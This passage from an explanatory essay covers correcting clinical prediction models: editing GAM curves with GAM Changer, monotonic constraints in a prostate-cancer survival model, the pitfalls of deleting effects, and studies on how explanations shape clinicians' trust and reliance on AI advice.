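A clinician can change part of an effect instead of deleting it. *Interpretability, Then What?* (Wang, Kale and colleagues, 2022) describes GAM Changer, a tool built for making such edits. A physician on the team used it to edit a model that used the records of 26,564 children to predict which of them would receive treatment for sepsis.

The physician replaced a peak at 96°F in the temperature curve with a straight line, because there is no physiological reason for 96°F to be more dangerous than 95°F. The physician also flattened a dip between 103 and 104°F, which could have made very feverish children seem safer than they were. The team suspected that the dip appeared because doctors had waited to see whether fever medicine worked, so some children got sepsis treatment too late to be counted in the records.

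Above 104°F, the physician used a command that makes a curve rise or stay level throughout a chosen range. If $f_b$ is the original height of the curve in interval $b$ and $n_b$ is the number of patients there, the tool finds new heights $g_b$ that minimise

$$\sum_b n_b (g_b - f_b)^2 \quad\text{subject to}\quad g_1 \le g_2 \le g_3 \le \dots$$

Suppose 300 children fall in an interval with a height of 0.8 and 100 fall in the next one, with a height of 0.5. The tool gives both intervals the weighted average, 0.725. This raises the log-odds for the 100 children in the dip but slightly lowers them for the other 300. A physician worried mainly about missing sick children might prefer to raise only the dip.

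GAM Changer has several safeguards. It recalculates the model's performance after each edit, for all patients or for a subgroup, and shows which other characteristics are unusually common among the affected patients. An edit for very old patients, for example, affects more women than men. It also logs the edits, so that users can undo them and record their reasons.

The performance figures are least helpful when the records are flawed. If the sepsis records miss late treatments, a correct edit can lower the model's measured performance because the model no longer reproduces that error.

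### Constraining the model before training

In *On Aligning Prediction Models with Clinical Experiential Learning*, Vallon, Overman and colleagues (2025) corrected curves by retraining the model. They used US records of 85,432 men who had surgery or radiation for prostate cancer, 74.9% of whom were alive ten years later. They trained an XGBoost model with 23 predictors on 68,345 of these patients, and it had an AUROC of 0.77 on the rest.

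The team drew marginal curves showing how predicted survival changed with tumour stage, the level of prostate-specific antigen (PSA, a blood marker) and Gleason pattern (a grade for how abnormal the cancer cells look). All three curves went up and down, whereas clinicians would expect survival to fall steadily as each of these measures increases. This happened even in ranges with many patients, so a shortage of data could not fully explain it.

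Five clinicians then answered a survey about how an increase in each predictor would affect survival if the others stayed the same. From the majority answers and a discussion with the main clinical collaborator, the team chose nine predictors for which survival should never rise. They retrained XGBoost with the constraint

$$F(x_j', x_{-j}) \le F(x_j, x_{-j}) \quad\text{whenever } x_j' > x_j$$

where $F$ is predicted survival. The curves became steady declines and the AUROC was still 0.77.

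The constraint applies to every combination of the other predictors, so it forbids any interaction in which a higher PSA goes with better survival in one group of patients, even if the average curve falls.

To see whether constraints reduce accuracy when there is less data, the team trained both versions on 300 random samples at each of 18 sizes, from 100 to 8,000 patients. The constrained version did better with 100 or 200 patients, and the two did equally well with more. When the team reversed the constraints, forcing survival to rise with stage and PSA, performance was worse at every size. Comparing performance can therefore reveal a badly wrong belief, but a smaller error in the clinicians' beliefs might have gone unnoticed because the constrained and unconstrained versions performed equally well above 200 patients.

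Vallon and colleagues also tested whether clinicians would prefer the constrained model. Six clinicians each reviewed 36 patients, with two bar charts of SHAP values per patient, one from each model, and picked the prediction they thought was better. They chose the constrained model 47.7% of the time (95% confidence interval 41.2% to 54.2%), which is not distinguishable from chance.

Clinicians were more likely to choose the constrained model when the two models' SHAP values differed more, with the odds rising by about a third for each unit of difference (p = 0.031). The paper presents this as first evidence that clinicians can tell the models apart, which seems generous. If they chose the constrained model just under half the time overall, they probably chose it well under half the time when the explanations were similar.

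Bar charts were also a poor way to show what the constraint had changed. Each bar gives the contribution of one patient's PSA, but clinicians would need to compare neighbouring PSA values to see where the curve goes in the wrong direction. The experiment therefore does not show whether clinicians would have preferred the constrained model if they had seen its curves.

### When is a correction right?

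The strongest reason to remove an effect is evidence other than the curve's appearance. For example, the hospital could confirm that the clotting test had changed and knew that the old pattern would not return. Removing an effect because it has "no clear meaning" is much harder to justify, since that judgment may reflect the reviewers' knowledge as much as the model's quality.

An implausible effect can also be a true feature of the records, like the lower death rate of pneumonia patients with asthma. Deleting that effect makes the model worse at predicting who will die under current care but safer for deciding who needs care, though it may still be unsafe. In the earlier invented example, the model would then give asthma patients about the same 9% risk as everyone else, although their risk with ordinary care is 20%. To raise the curve to the right height, a clinician would need to know their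 risk without intensive care, which the curve cannot show.

Deletion is even less effective when predictors are correlated. *Considerations When Learning Additive Explanations for Black-Box Models* (2018) notes that when components are correlated, there is no one correct additive explanation. Suppose a model's log-odds are $-0.8x_1$, and a second standardised measurement, $x_2$, has a correlation of 0.6 with $x_1$. If a team removes $x_1$ and refits by least squares, $x_2$ gets a coefficient of −0.48. The suspicious effect is now smaller but attributed to $x_2$, where reviewers may find it more plausible.

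Deleting a curve without refitting avoids this shift but can leave related curves wrong. The Münster team removed two of the four curves for body temperature. The algorithm had fitted all four together, so each may have compensated for the others. Doctors on the design team for the 2020 evaluation had faced a similar problem with the Glasgow Coma Scale, which measures consciousness. The total score and the component scores each had a curve, and none of the curves made sense on its own.

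The reviewers found no effect in the readmission model that reproduced a disparity in care. This doesn't establish that the model is fair, because a disparity could be spread over many correlated predictors without being visible in any single curve. Comparing predictions and outcomes between groups of patients would be a better check.

Clinicians' beliefs can be wrong too. Among intensive-care patients on dialysis, those with lower creatinine died more often, possibly because they had less muscle. Many clinicians would expect the opposite, and a constraint that forced risk to rise with creatinine would remove this pattern from the model before the team could learn from it. A team can guard against this by keeping the original model, recording the reason for each change, and comparing both versions on later patients, especially those whose predictions changed most.

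### Trust and correct reliance

Readable explanations seem to make clinicians trust a model more. Ríos-Díaz (2026), in *Social signals dominate clinician trust in medical AI*, asked 275 Spanish health professionals to rate 16 written scenarios. Explainability had an effect of 0.63 on trust, about six times that of the system's stated accuracy (0.10). A familiar interface (0.71) and agreement among colleagues (0.64) mattered as much as explainability. The small effect of accuracy depends partly on how much accuracy varied between scenarios, and the ratings don't measure how clinicians would act with real patients.

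Professionals give a different answer when researchers ask them directly. Professionals interviewed for *The Challenges of AI Applications in Health Care* described accuracy and reliability as the basis of trust. In *Towards HCXAI*, a survey of 41 professionals by Cadena-Yanez, Bernardini and Gómez, clinical validation and bias ranked above explainability. These results are compatible with the Spanish ones, because people may believe that accuracy matters most and still respond more to an explanation. Mingels and Penders (2026) reanalysed interviews with eight clinicians and eight AI experts in the Netherlands and found that the clinicians wanted guidance on how to act more than they wanted technical transparency.

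More trust in a model helps patients only if clinicians follow its good advice and reject its bad advice. Suppose a model is right about 80 of 100 patients, and an explanation increases clinicians' trust so that they follow 90% of its advice instead of 70%, whether the advice is right or wrong. They now follow 72 correct recommendations instead of 56, but also 18 wrong ones instead of 14, because the explanation hasn't made them better at noticing the model's mistakes.

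According to *When Reasoning looks like Hidden Understanding* (2026), almost all types of explanation change how much weight clinicians give to AI advice, without necessarily helping them tell correct advice from incorrect advice. The scoping review *Factors influencing the effectiveness of artificial intelligence-assisted decision-making in medicine* found that clinicians performed substantially worse when the advice was wrong. It also found that explanations often, but not always, increased trust in accurate systems and reduced it in error-prone ones. Explanations may also produce too much trust, according to the systematic review *How Explainable Artificial Intelligence Can Increase or Decrease Clinicians’ Trust in AI*.

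*Augmenting Clinical Decision-Making with an Interactive and Interpretable AI Copilot* (2026), a study in kidney medicine and obstetrics, found that an interpretable tool made clinicians significantly more confident but not significantly more accurate. HospiMedica's *New Study Highlights Benefits and Risks of AI Explanations in Clinical Diagnosis* describes an experiment, published in August 2026, in which clinicians did best when they saw the AI's prediction without an explanation. Digital Health Insights, apparently reporting on the same experiment, adds that the difference was not statistically significant and that explanations brought physicians' confidence closer to their accuracy. A language model generated those explanations, so the result may not apply to effect curves.

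Neither these studies nor any known trial appears to have tested whether effect curves improve clinicians' decisions. The closest evidence, such as the 2020 evaluation, is about how well people read the plots. Curves could also help patients even if no doctor looks at the plots during a consultation. Hegselmann and colleagues argued in 2020 that clinicians often have no time to check an explanation for each patient, so it may be better for a team to check the whole model once. A trial of that idea would compare patients' outcomes under the original model and the inspected one. The readmission study compared only the two models' predictive performance.
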